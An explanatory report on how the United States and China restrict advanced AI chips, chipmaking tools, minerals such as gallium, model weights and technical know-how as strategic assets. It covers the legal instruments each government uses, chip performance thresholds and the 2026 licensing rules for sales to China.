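# How the United States and China control AI and semiconductor technology as strategic assets

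## What do the two governments control, and why do they call it strategic?

The United States and China each restrict who may obtain advanced computer chips, the machines and materials used to make them, the artificial intelligence (AI) models that run on them, and the engineering knowledge behind all of these. Both governments class them as matters of national security. They rely mainly on export controls, which are rules that ban sending a good, software or technology abroad or require a government licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US rules, and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs China's system.

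The two governments restrict different parts of the same supply chain, each where its own side is strong. American rules mainly cover AI chips and the equipment for making them. In November 2026 BIS extended those rules to Chinese developers who rent American chips in overseas data centres, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by the research firm Rhodium Group. China has mostly restricted minerals that chipmakers need and technologies listed in an official catalogue.

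### From raw material to trained model

The chain starts with silicon, which smelters make from quartz, and small quantities of metals such as gallium, which is used in laser diodes, telecommunications equipment and some high-performance computers. China dominates production of both. It accounts for 99 percent of primary gallium production, according to *Gallium*, the US Geological Survey's annual data sheet (Schnebele, 2026). The United States has produced no primary gallium since 1987. China's share of silicon metal production is 87 percent, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that measures how concentrated each step of the chain is (Akimitsu, 2026).

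A chip factory then uses light to print circuits onto wafers of purified silicon. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Other chipmaking equipment comes from slightly more companies, with five firms holding 70 percent of the market, according to Akimitsu's figures.

US companies dominate chip design. Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips built for the arithmetic that AI needs. Its share of installed computing power is lower, at just over 60 percent according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), because Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. China's main contender is Huawei. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing power at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

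Nvidia does not make its own chips. According to Stanford HAI, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chip production at 92 percent, but that figure seems to come from a 2021 study and is best read as a rough estimate.

An accelerator also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory does this by stacking several memory chips and placing them right beside the processor. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that memory and assembly therefore matter as much as the processor itself. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron supply all high-bandwidth memory. TSMC also does about 90 percent of the next step, advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit.

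The finished chips go into data centres, mostly American ones. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. A different Epoch AI dataset, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That figure counts chips by owner, not location, and excludes smuggled ones.

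The American lead is much smaller at the last step, the trained model. In Akimitsu's 2025 sample of 164 frontier models (those near the leading edge), Chinese organisations released 79 and American organisations 68. Release counts are a poor guide to quality, but *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which considers both performance and adoption, also rates China and the American-led group of economies as level on models.

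Goujon and colleagues' wider verdict depends on which parts of the chain are counted. They argue that Washington looks mainly at chips, cloud computing and models, which makes the United States look stronger than it is. They add energy, where they find that China leads, and raw materials and connected devices, where they find it dominant. They also count the United States together with its partners, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union. Without those partners, the United States loses much of its advantage in making chips.

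### Dual use

Nearly everything on this chain is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The chips that train a chatbot can also train a model that sorts intercepted signals. Gallium compounds are used in LEDs and mobile phones, and Schnebele notes that they have no effective substitute in many defence applications. Goujon and colleagues describe Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as able to find and exploit previously unknown software flaws on its own, which is useful to both companies repairing their systems and intruders breaking into them.

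An official deciding on a licence therefore learns little from the item itself. They must either judge the buyer and the stated use, or set a performance threshold and treat everything above it as sensitive.

### What makes a step a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step with few suppliers that customers cannot replace quickly. Economists measure the first of these properties with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's share of a market, adds up the squares and multiplies the sum by 10,000:

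HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

A market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. US competition agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu's scores rise with distance from the finished model: about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, 1,410 for cloud computing, 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, 8,100 for advanced packaging, 9,804 for gallium and 10,000 for EUV machines. When Akimitsu counts countries instead of firms, the score for models exceeds 5,500, because almost all the developers are American or Chinese.

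Gallium shows why replacement is slow. The metal is not scarce, since it occurs as a trace in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and Schnebele estimates that the world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of it. China's advantage is its plants. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016, and Chinese plants can now make 1.6 million kilograms a year, while world output is about 900,000. Akimitsu argues that private firms have not built new plants because they would face a rival able to flood the market. The pattern is similar for other minerals. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) ranks China as the largest producer of 39 minerals in 2023, though it has a much smaller share of the world's reserves.

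The danger is losing access to an input altogether, because a manufacturer that cannot get gallium, for example, cannot make a part that requires it. A higher price would hardly matter, since it raises the cost of the finished product by roughly the percentage increase times the input's share of total cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add a tenth of a percent. The United States imported only about $15 million worth of gallium metal in 2025.

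China is in the same position with high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of AI computing power, already under 4 percent of Nvidia's, could drop to around 1 percent by 2028 if the company cannot get foreign memory.

Neither country can run the semiconductor supply chain alone. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how American designers and cloud companies depend on Asian factories, which in turn depend on foreign equipment and materials. Epoch AI, which modelled a Taiwan crisis and a broader decoupling, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But the American position depends on production steps carried out in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so Washington needs those governments to cooperate or has to apply its own law to their companies.

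### A chip, a file and a person

Chips are the easiest of the controlled items to track. Few factories make them, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal that would need inspectors to count them, points out that their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits make them recognisable. They are harder to count after the first sale. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a common unit for such comparisons, were smuggled into China through 2025. Customers can also rent time on chips over a network, and border checks do not stop this remote access.

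A trained model is a file of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who holds the file can copy and run it. The model can be controlled only while the developer keeps the file private and lets customers query the model remotely. Anthropic kept the file for Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, so it could shut the model off for every user when the US government applied export controls days after the launch. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, because anyone may download its weights. Goujon and colleagues list the impossibility of revoking access among the reasons companies choose these models. Even a closed model reveals something through its answers, because a rival can train another model on them, a practice called distillation.

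Know-how is the hardest to control because much of it exists only in the heads of engineers, who change jobs and move between countries. American law tries to control it by treating the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a study by the Berlin institute MERICS, calls flows of talent the backbone of AI innovation worldwide. Rules meant to stop knowledge from leaving may therefore also keep out the people who bring it in, a drawback that chip controls don't have.

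### The American reasons

The standard statement of the American position is a speech that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave on 16 September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the technologies that would matter most over the coming decade. He said advances in computing were sources of economic growth and were also driving military modernisation. Earlier governments had followed a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan dropped that approach and said that, for advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as ..."

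The two aims lead to different rules. Under a sliding scale, the limit on what a rival may buy rises as American technology improves, which keeps the gap between them about the same. A government that wants the largest possible lead has no such reason to raise the limit. Sullivan also saw a second purpose for export controls. Pointing to the sanctions on Russia, he said the controls could become a "new strategic asset" that could harm adversaries and, over time, weaken them on the battlefield. Within weeks, the administration issued its first broad controls on chips for China.

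The Trump administration kept the military argument and added a commercial one. In its July 2025 plan, available in the AGORA policy database as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration claimed that advanced computing power enables "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities" and concluded that adversaries should not have it. It noted that America and its close allies hold "near-monopolies" on many parts of chipmaking, and it proposed new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. It also urged the export of complete American AI systems to allies, arguing that those countries would otherwise buy from rivals.

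The United States has since applied that second argument to China itself. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences case by case for chips that perform up to the level of Nvidia's H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips. Selling a rival older chips while keeping the newest at home looks much like the sliding scale that Sullivan had given up.

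Rhodium Group attributes the disagreement to different forecasts of AI progress. Anthropic and others who want tight controls expect AI systems to build their own successors soon. That would make even a short lead decisive, and a lead "as large as possible" would be a sensible target. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others who oppose tight controls expect a gradual process, in which denying chips to China mainly speeds up its efforts to do without them. In that case, the United States would be making sacrifices for a lead that shrinks over time.

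### The Chinese reasons

China's general doctrine is the "comprehensive national security concept", which Xi Jinping introduced in 2014. It treats the economy and technology as parts of national security, on the same footing as defence. Its scope is very wide. In a speech to the Communist Party's main economic commission on 10 April 2020, Xi invoked it as a guide for planning cities (the English translation calls it "overall national security").

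That speech, *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development* (Xi, 2020), is also the clearest primary text on supply chains. Drawing on the disruption of the pandemic, Xi set China two tasks. The first was to close the gaps in its supply chains, so that it could supply itself "at critical moments" in fields tied to national security and have at least one alternative source for every important product. The second was to build on its strengths and "tighten international production chains' dependence on China".

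In the Chinese text, the purpose of that dependence is to let China retaliate against, and deter, foreigners who cut off its supply. The English translation published by the think tank CSIS misleadingly refers to deterrent capabilities "based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners". The Chinese wording fits better with a later passage in which Xi opposed the "weaponization" of supply chains. But the difference is one of intent, since a capacity to answer a cut-off is also a capacity to start one, and a foreign buyer cannot tell in advance which is intended. Xi's examples of strong industries were high-speed rail, electric power equipment, new energy and communications equipment. He did not list minerals, which became China's most effective source of leverage.

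Xi gave this speech more than two years before the American chip controls of October 2022, so those controls cannot have started China's drive for self-reliance. MERICS similarly concludes that the Party had long viewed science and technology as a security matter, and that American policy turned an existing ambition into a necessity.

### Timeline

MERICS documents the American steps of 2022 and 2023, Schnebele the Chinese ones, and IFP and Rhodium Group those of 2026.

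- April 2018: The United States restricts the Chinese telecoms company ZTE's access to American technology; President Trump later relents.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- August 2023: China places gallium under export controls.
- October 2023: The United States widens its chip controls to more products, among them Nvidia's A800 and H800.
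- December 2024: China bans gallium exports to the United States.
- November 2025: China lifts that ban for one year, during a trade truce with Washington.
- January 2026: BIS opens the way to case-by-case licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200.
- November 2026: BIS restricts Chinese developers' use of American chips in overseas data centres.

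## What legal powers does each government use?

Since August 2018, the United States has controlled exports of chips and AI mainly under one statute, the Export Control Reform Act. China controls these exports through two systems, one for dual-use items and an older one for technology. It has also added laws for retaliating against foreign sanctions.

### The American statute and its regulations

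Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) as part of the annual defence bill. The act lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, according to the agency's November 2026 notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*. BIS may also keep a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten American security or foreign policy, and restrict what they can obtain. It can change its rules without first publishing a draft for comment.

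BIS exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The first step in applying them is to work out whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter that defines this scope, there are four main ways for an item to qualify:

- It is in the United States, even if only in transit.
- It is of American origin, wherever it is now.
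- It comes from a foreign factory but contains more than a set share of controlled American content.
- It comes from a foreign factory that used certain American technology, software or equipment.

Published information falls outside the regulations, and so do the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish.

Whether an item subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) needs a licence depends on where it appears on the Commerce Control List, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. Many ordinary goods are subject to the EAR but do not appear on the list, and most of them are exported without a licence.

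### The Entity List and "is informed" letters

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Some entries carry a numbered footnote that applies stricter rules to goods made outside the United States.

A listed company can try to get around the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. To stop this, BIS issued a rule in September 2025 that extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations. BIS suspended the rule that November and has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The online text of the regulations still included the 50 percent wording in April 2026, even though the rule was not in effect.

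BIS can also restrict one company without publishing a rule. It sends the company a notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, saying that a particular item or transaction needs a licence. For foreign-made goods, only two senior officials can make this decision. They can give notice orally, but a written version must follow within two working days. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so two competitors may face different rules for the same product. The controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 came by letter.

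### American content and American tools

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product shipped to most destinations, including China, stays outside US jurisdiction if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value. The limit is 10 percent for a few countries under tighter embargoes, such as Cuba and Iran. A German machine worth $100,000 with $20,000 of controlled American parts would therefore be outside US jurisdiction if shipped to China, but not if shipped to Cuba.

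For some goods the limit on controlled American content is zero, so a single controlled American chip inside certain advanced chipmaking machines is enough to give BIS jurisdiction over a shipment to China. BIS also sets a zero limit for some lithography machines that customers will use to make advanced chips, unless the exporting country controls the machines itself. Japan added such equipment to its own control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. This exception gives allies a reason to write their own controls, since their companies then answer to their own government.

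The de minimis rule does little to control chips, because the American machines that make them leave no parts inside. The Foreign Direct Product Rule fills this gap by covering foreign goods that are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software. It also covers goods from a factory when the factory itself, or a "major component" of it, is such a product. BIS defines a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one essential American machine on the production line is enough to bring the goods under the rule.

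The foreign direct product rule is a family of rules, each with its own list of products and destinations. According to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, the licence requirement for Entity List companies with "footnote 1" dates from August 2020. A notice in the Federal Register (2022) gathered the existing versions into a single section. Separate versions now cover advanced computing, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, among others.

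### A Chinese chip made in Taiwan

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI accelerator and hires a factory in Taiwan to make it. The factory uses American machines for several essential steps. The Shanghai company wants the finished chips sent to China.

1. **Location and origin.** The chip is in Taiwan, and its design is Chinese. It is neither in the United States nor American in origin, so BIS has no jurisdiction on these grounds.
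2. **American content.** There are no American parts in the chip, so it is below the 25 percent limit. BIS has no jurisdiction on this ground either.
3. **American tools.** The advanced computing version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule has two product conditions. An essential machine must derive from listed American technology, and the chip must belong to a controlled category such as 3A090, which covers advanced AI chips. This chip meets both.
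4. **Destination.** The same version applies to chips going to "any location worldwide". The chip is now subject to the EAR.
5. **Licence.** China belongs to the group of countries under a US arms embargo, and advanced AI chips need a licence to go there. The factory cannot legally ship without one.

At the third step, when a factory or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip that meets certain criteria, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090 and is meant for data centres. An exporter that objects that the chip is not an advanced AI chip has to show that it is not. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide reach and narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

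If the Shanghai company orders a modest phone chip instead, the advanced computing version of the rule does not apply. BIS still has jurisdiction if the company has a footnote 1 or footnote 4 entry on the Entity List, because the versions of the rule for those entries have no performance threshold. They apply whenever the exporter knows that the listed company is a buyer, user or other party to the deal. If the company is not on the list, the factory can usually ship the chip without US approval.

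The advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule can apply American law even to a chip's design file. It covers production technology that a Chinese company has developed for an advanced AI chip, if the technology was produced with listed American software. The Bureau of Industry and Security can enforce these claims of jurisdiction with a denial order, a serious threat to a factory that uses many American machines because it bars the company from dealing in goods subject to the Export Administration Regulations.

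### China's two systems

China's best-known export controls, such as those on gallium, come from its dual-use system. Trivium China's *China is rethinking its industrial technology export controls*, an analysis by a research firm that follows Chinese policy, distinguishes this system from the technology catalogue, which has a different legal basis. MOFCOM has kept the catalogue, a list of industrial know-how, since 2001.

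China's dual-use export controls are based on the Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020, and on regulations that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2024. The regulations replaced separate rules on nuclear, chemical, biological and missile-related goods, according to a translation by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They put the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) in charge of deciding which items to control, where they may go and who may receive them. A report from China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch network of China specialists, describes the 2020 law as a shift from non-proliferation towards economic statecraft. It notes that "dual-use" could cover nearly all cutting-edge technologies.

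An exporter of a listed item applies to MOFCOM for a licence and submits documents on the contract, the item and the end user. With the State Council's approval, MOFCOM can also ban exports of an item to a country or a named company. It keeps a list of foreign companies that may not receive dual-use items, which is the closest Chinese equivalent of the US Entity List.

The technology catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and on regulations from 2002. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* explains that these regulations sort technology into three groups. Prohibited technologies may not be exported, restricted ones need MOFCOM's approval, and all others may be exported freely, although the exporter must register the contract. "Export" here includes selling or licensing a patent, providing technical services and transferring know-how through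 an investment. A merger or joint venture can therefore need approval even if no goods cross the border.

China added AI to its catalogue of export-controlled technologies during the dispute over TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In August 2020 President Trump signed an order banning transactions with ByteDance. Three weeks later China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) restricted exports of "personalized information push" technology, which selects content for each user, and of some interfaces for interacting with AI. A foreign buyer of TikTok would then have needed Beijing's approval to get the app's recommendation algorithm.

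MOFCOM later proposed loosening the interface entry by limiting it to Chinese and minority languages, according to Akin's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment to the Catalogs* (2022). A full revised catalogue followed in December 2023. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, the next changes came in July 2025, when MOFCOM added technology for battery cathodes and lithium extraction, rewrote an entry on gallium extraction and removed traditional Chinese building techniques. A draft from October 2026 would add 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI.

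Trivium China calls the dual-use controls on minerals "geopolitical weapons" and the catalogue "routine industrial policy". This distinction fits the law better than Beijing's use of it. The timing of the 2020 additions suggests that officials also saw the catalogue as a way to respond to Washington. Gallium now falls under both systems. The dual-use rules cover the metal, while the catalogue covers a method of extracting it that a foreign company might want so it could stop buying gallium from China.

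Some of the sharpest criticism of the catalogue comes from inside the Chinese state. In March 2026 researchers at four government-affiliated institutes called its management "weak", and Trivium China summarises their complaint as opaque, slow and reactive. They proposed restricting a technology only if it passes three tests, which they modelled on American practice:

- China must lead the world in it, and it must be strategically important.
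- It must be mature enough to control, and buyers must have trouble finding it elsewhere.
- The cost to China of restricting it must be acceptable.

In a trial run, the researchers identified 63 technologies in which China leads or is competing for the lead. But they lacked the data to check for foreign substitutes or estimate the costs, so they could not confirm that the 63 pass the tests. The paper is not government policy, although Trivium China expects senior officials to take it seriously.

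China also broadened the Foreign Trade Law, which ranks above the catalogue, in a December 2025 revision effective 1 March 2026. Geopolitechs' *Strengthening Legal Toolkit for International Economic Confrontation*, an analysis with translated articles, points to a new clause that allows restrictions in "any other circumstances" that require them. Previously, officials needed support from another law, a regulation or a treaty to go beyond the listed grounds. The revision also lets the government take any necessary measures on trade in goods and technology during "other emergency situations in international relations", whereas the old text required a war or a threat to international peace.

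### China's laws against foreign sanctions

China's other powers target foreign companies and governments that act against Chinese interests. MOFCOM created the Unreliable Entity List in 2020 to punish foreign companies that harm China's security or cut off Chinese customers for non-commercial reasons. MOFCOM can bar listed companies from trading with China or investing there. The revised Foreign Trade Law now gives MOFCOM a similar power over trade by statute, and forbids shippers, warehouses and online platforms to help a banned company evade the ban. Geopolitechs notes that the power may cover deals that involve no Chinese company, as long as they are "related to China".

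China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government retaliate against people and organisations involved in sanctions on China. Its implementing rules allow officials to block data transfers, stop people from leaving the country and seize intellectual property, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). In April 2026, the State Council added two regulations, one on threats to supply chains and one on foreign laws that China considers overreaching. Reed Smith, another law firm, reports that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) then issued its first blocking order against US sanctions, which forbids companies to comply with the sanctions it covers.

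Both governments review foreign acquisitions for security risks. Under rules in force since January 2021, an office led by China's planning agency and MOFCOM can examine investments that would give a foreign investor control of a company in a sensitive field, including important information technology. It can block the deal, and its decision is final. The American counterpart is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States.

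### How the powers compare

American rules are much more specific than Chinese ones about what they cover. They identify individual types of chipmaking machine and, in places, the exact American software whose use brings a foreign product under US law. The Chinese catalogue also describes individual technologies, but in CSET's translation the four grounds for prohibiting a technology, which include national security and public morality, are the same as those for restricting it, so they don't show why MOFCOM prohibits one technology and only restricts another. China's dual-use regulations list factors for judging destination countries, but Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024) shows that the list ends with any "other factors that need to be considered".

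Detailed rules still leave American officials with a lot of discretion. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule, but most of it formally remained in force until November 2026. Morrison Foerster describes the confusion this caused over which parts still applied. The agency that issues a rule also doesn't always write it. When BIS (2026) announced its November 2026 rule on remote access, it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

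Chinese officials have used their discretion more openly for political ends. MOFCOM (2026) cited remarks by Japan's leader about Taiwan when it tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026.

Both governments can act within days. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. In July 2026, MOFCOM (2026) restricted exports to 14 EU entities the day after the EU sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. Routine procedures are slower. MOFCOM may take up to 45 working days to review a dual-use licence application, according to Thomson Reuters, and it revised the technology catalogue only four times between 2001 and 2025. In October 2026, MOFCOM avoided that delay with *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which invited comments on the draft additions but required exporters to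 register any transfer of the listed technologies from the day of publication.

Companies have little chance of overturning an export-control decision in court in either country. ECRA exempts BIS's work from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, under which companies normally sue federal agencies. In China, an exporter whose application fails can ask for administrative reconsideration, but the Export Control Law makes the outcome final. Chinese courts have a larger role in retaliation. Fangda Partners, a Chinese law firm, says the courts have used the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law to promote settlements and support compensation claims by Chinese businesses.

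Lobbying is easier to see in the United States than in China. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and allied governments, although the timing does not prove that the protests were decisive. In China, a ministry spokesperson told the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) that officials had consulted industry associations, companies, academics and the public before the July 2025 revision. It is harder to tell what the companies asked for or whether they got it.

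American law still reaches further abroad than Chinese law, but the gap is narrowing. Foreign goods that contain controlled Chinese components must comply with Chinese rules even if they are assembled outside China, according to a University of Cologne (2026) analysis. In April 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM, 2026) listed seven EU entities and also forbade people and organisations outside China from supplying them with dual-use items of Chinese origin. According to *As Trump reins in China tech curbs*, a news report republished by the WTO Center, China drew on the American Foreign Direct Product Rule for its October 2025 rules on rare earths, which set a content threshold of 0.1 percent. Beijing suspended those rules a month later.

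These claims can leave a company unable to comply with both countries' rules. Chinese companies need MOFCOM's approval before they cooperate with a foreign government's inspection, but an American licence may depend on that inspection. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) warns of a similar conflict for multinationals, which may break Chinese law by following foreign export controls.

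### The main criticisms

Critics of the American system object most to its reach and to the use of informal guidance to extend it. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* cites a Chinese trade specialist who points to three guidance documents, one of which warned of consequences for using American chips to train or run Chinese AI models. The documents were not formal law, but companies could hardly ignore them. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on these rules, raises a related concern about November 2026. It calls some of the government's statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals "contestable".

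BIS replies that the November rule stops companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. That is a good reason for a rule, but it does not justify telling companies that their earlier deals may have needed a licence.

Critics mainly accuse China of hypocrisy over export controls. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that Beijing accuses other governments of abusing such controls while using its own in "retaliatory and coercive" ways. An analysis from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, finds that Chinese law provides for retaliation, but sees American controls as a way to deny technology to adversaries that cannot respond in kind. China's hold over minerals casts doubt on the assumption that it cannot retaliate.

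When China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, presented the revised Foreign Trade Law, he said certain countries had suppressed and sanctioned China, so it needed better legal means to respond. This is a plausible defence of the July 2026 listings, which came a day after EU sanctions. It is much weaker for the controls on Japan, where the provocation MOFCOM named was a political statement.

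## How does the United States limit China's access to advanced chips and remote computing?

The United States limits how powerful the chips that companies sell to China may be. Since 19 November 2026 it has also limited how much computing power overseas data centres may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. It has both tightened and loosened the limit on chip sales since 2022. BIS will now consider licence applications for chips more than three times as powerful as its 2023 threshold, although Nvidia, the main seller, has stopped shipping them.

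### How BIS measures a chip

The October 2022 controls blocked Nvidia and its American rival AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes. The rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which they could exchange data with other chips. That speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together.

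Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800. These matched the computing power of its A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, so the controls didn't cover them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS had put too much weight on connection speed, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. It also says BIS underestimated how much a developer could do with a larger number of weaker chips.

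BIS dropped connection speed as a test in October 2023, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. The replacement, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), relies on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts.

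The 2023 rule set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. Under that threshold alone, companies would have had an incentive to split a large chip into several small ones, each below the limit, and wire them together. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also counted as advanced if its density was at least 5.92. For example, a chip of 400 square millimetres with a TPP of 4,000 has a density of 10, so the rule covered it even though its TPP was below 4,800. A lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

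### The AI Diffusion Rule

A threshold for shipments to China does not stop a Chinese company from buying chips through a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS dealt with this in November 2023 by requiring a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer was located. But a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could still buy the same chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

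The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. It sorted countries into three groups. Under its terms, eighteen close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could import chips with few restrictions, while China and other embargoed countries faced near-certain refusal. Most countries fell in the middle group, each with a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100 chips. Small orders did not count towards the quota, and data-centre operators that met security standards could qualify for separate allowances. The rule also covered the weights of some AI models.

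The quotas never had much practical effect. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

That decision left exporters unsure whether the older test of where a buyer's parent company is based still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved that test into its new worldwide requirement. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere outside the United States still needed a licence.

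### The H20 and the role of memory

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP is about 2,370, just below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, just below 3.2. Yet it can read from its memory faster than an H100. TPP does not measure memory speed, which often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly as it produces an answer.

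The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The chip had not changed, so the episode showed exporters that even a chip designed to meet the published thresholds could suddenly lose and regain its market.

When BIS next set a limit for China, it included memory speed. The approximate figures below come from the manufacturers' specifications.

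| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,990 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

### The terms for the H200

After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026 by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits are just above AMD's MI325X and well below Nvidia's B200.

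The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Exports must not delay any order from an American customer or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the number shipped for use in the United States.
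- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.
- The exporter must list remote users that are in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent is based there.

The volume cap ties China's supply to American demand. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China, and that number would stop growing once Americans switched to newer chips. The laboratory test is a weaker safeguard because it confirms only that a chip matches its description. BIS depends on the buyer's own checks to establish who ends up using the chip.

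Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. An H200 shipped from a third country still faces a presumption of denial, as does one for a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States first to qualify for case-by-case review.

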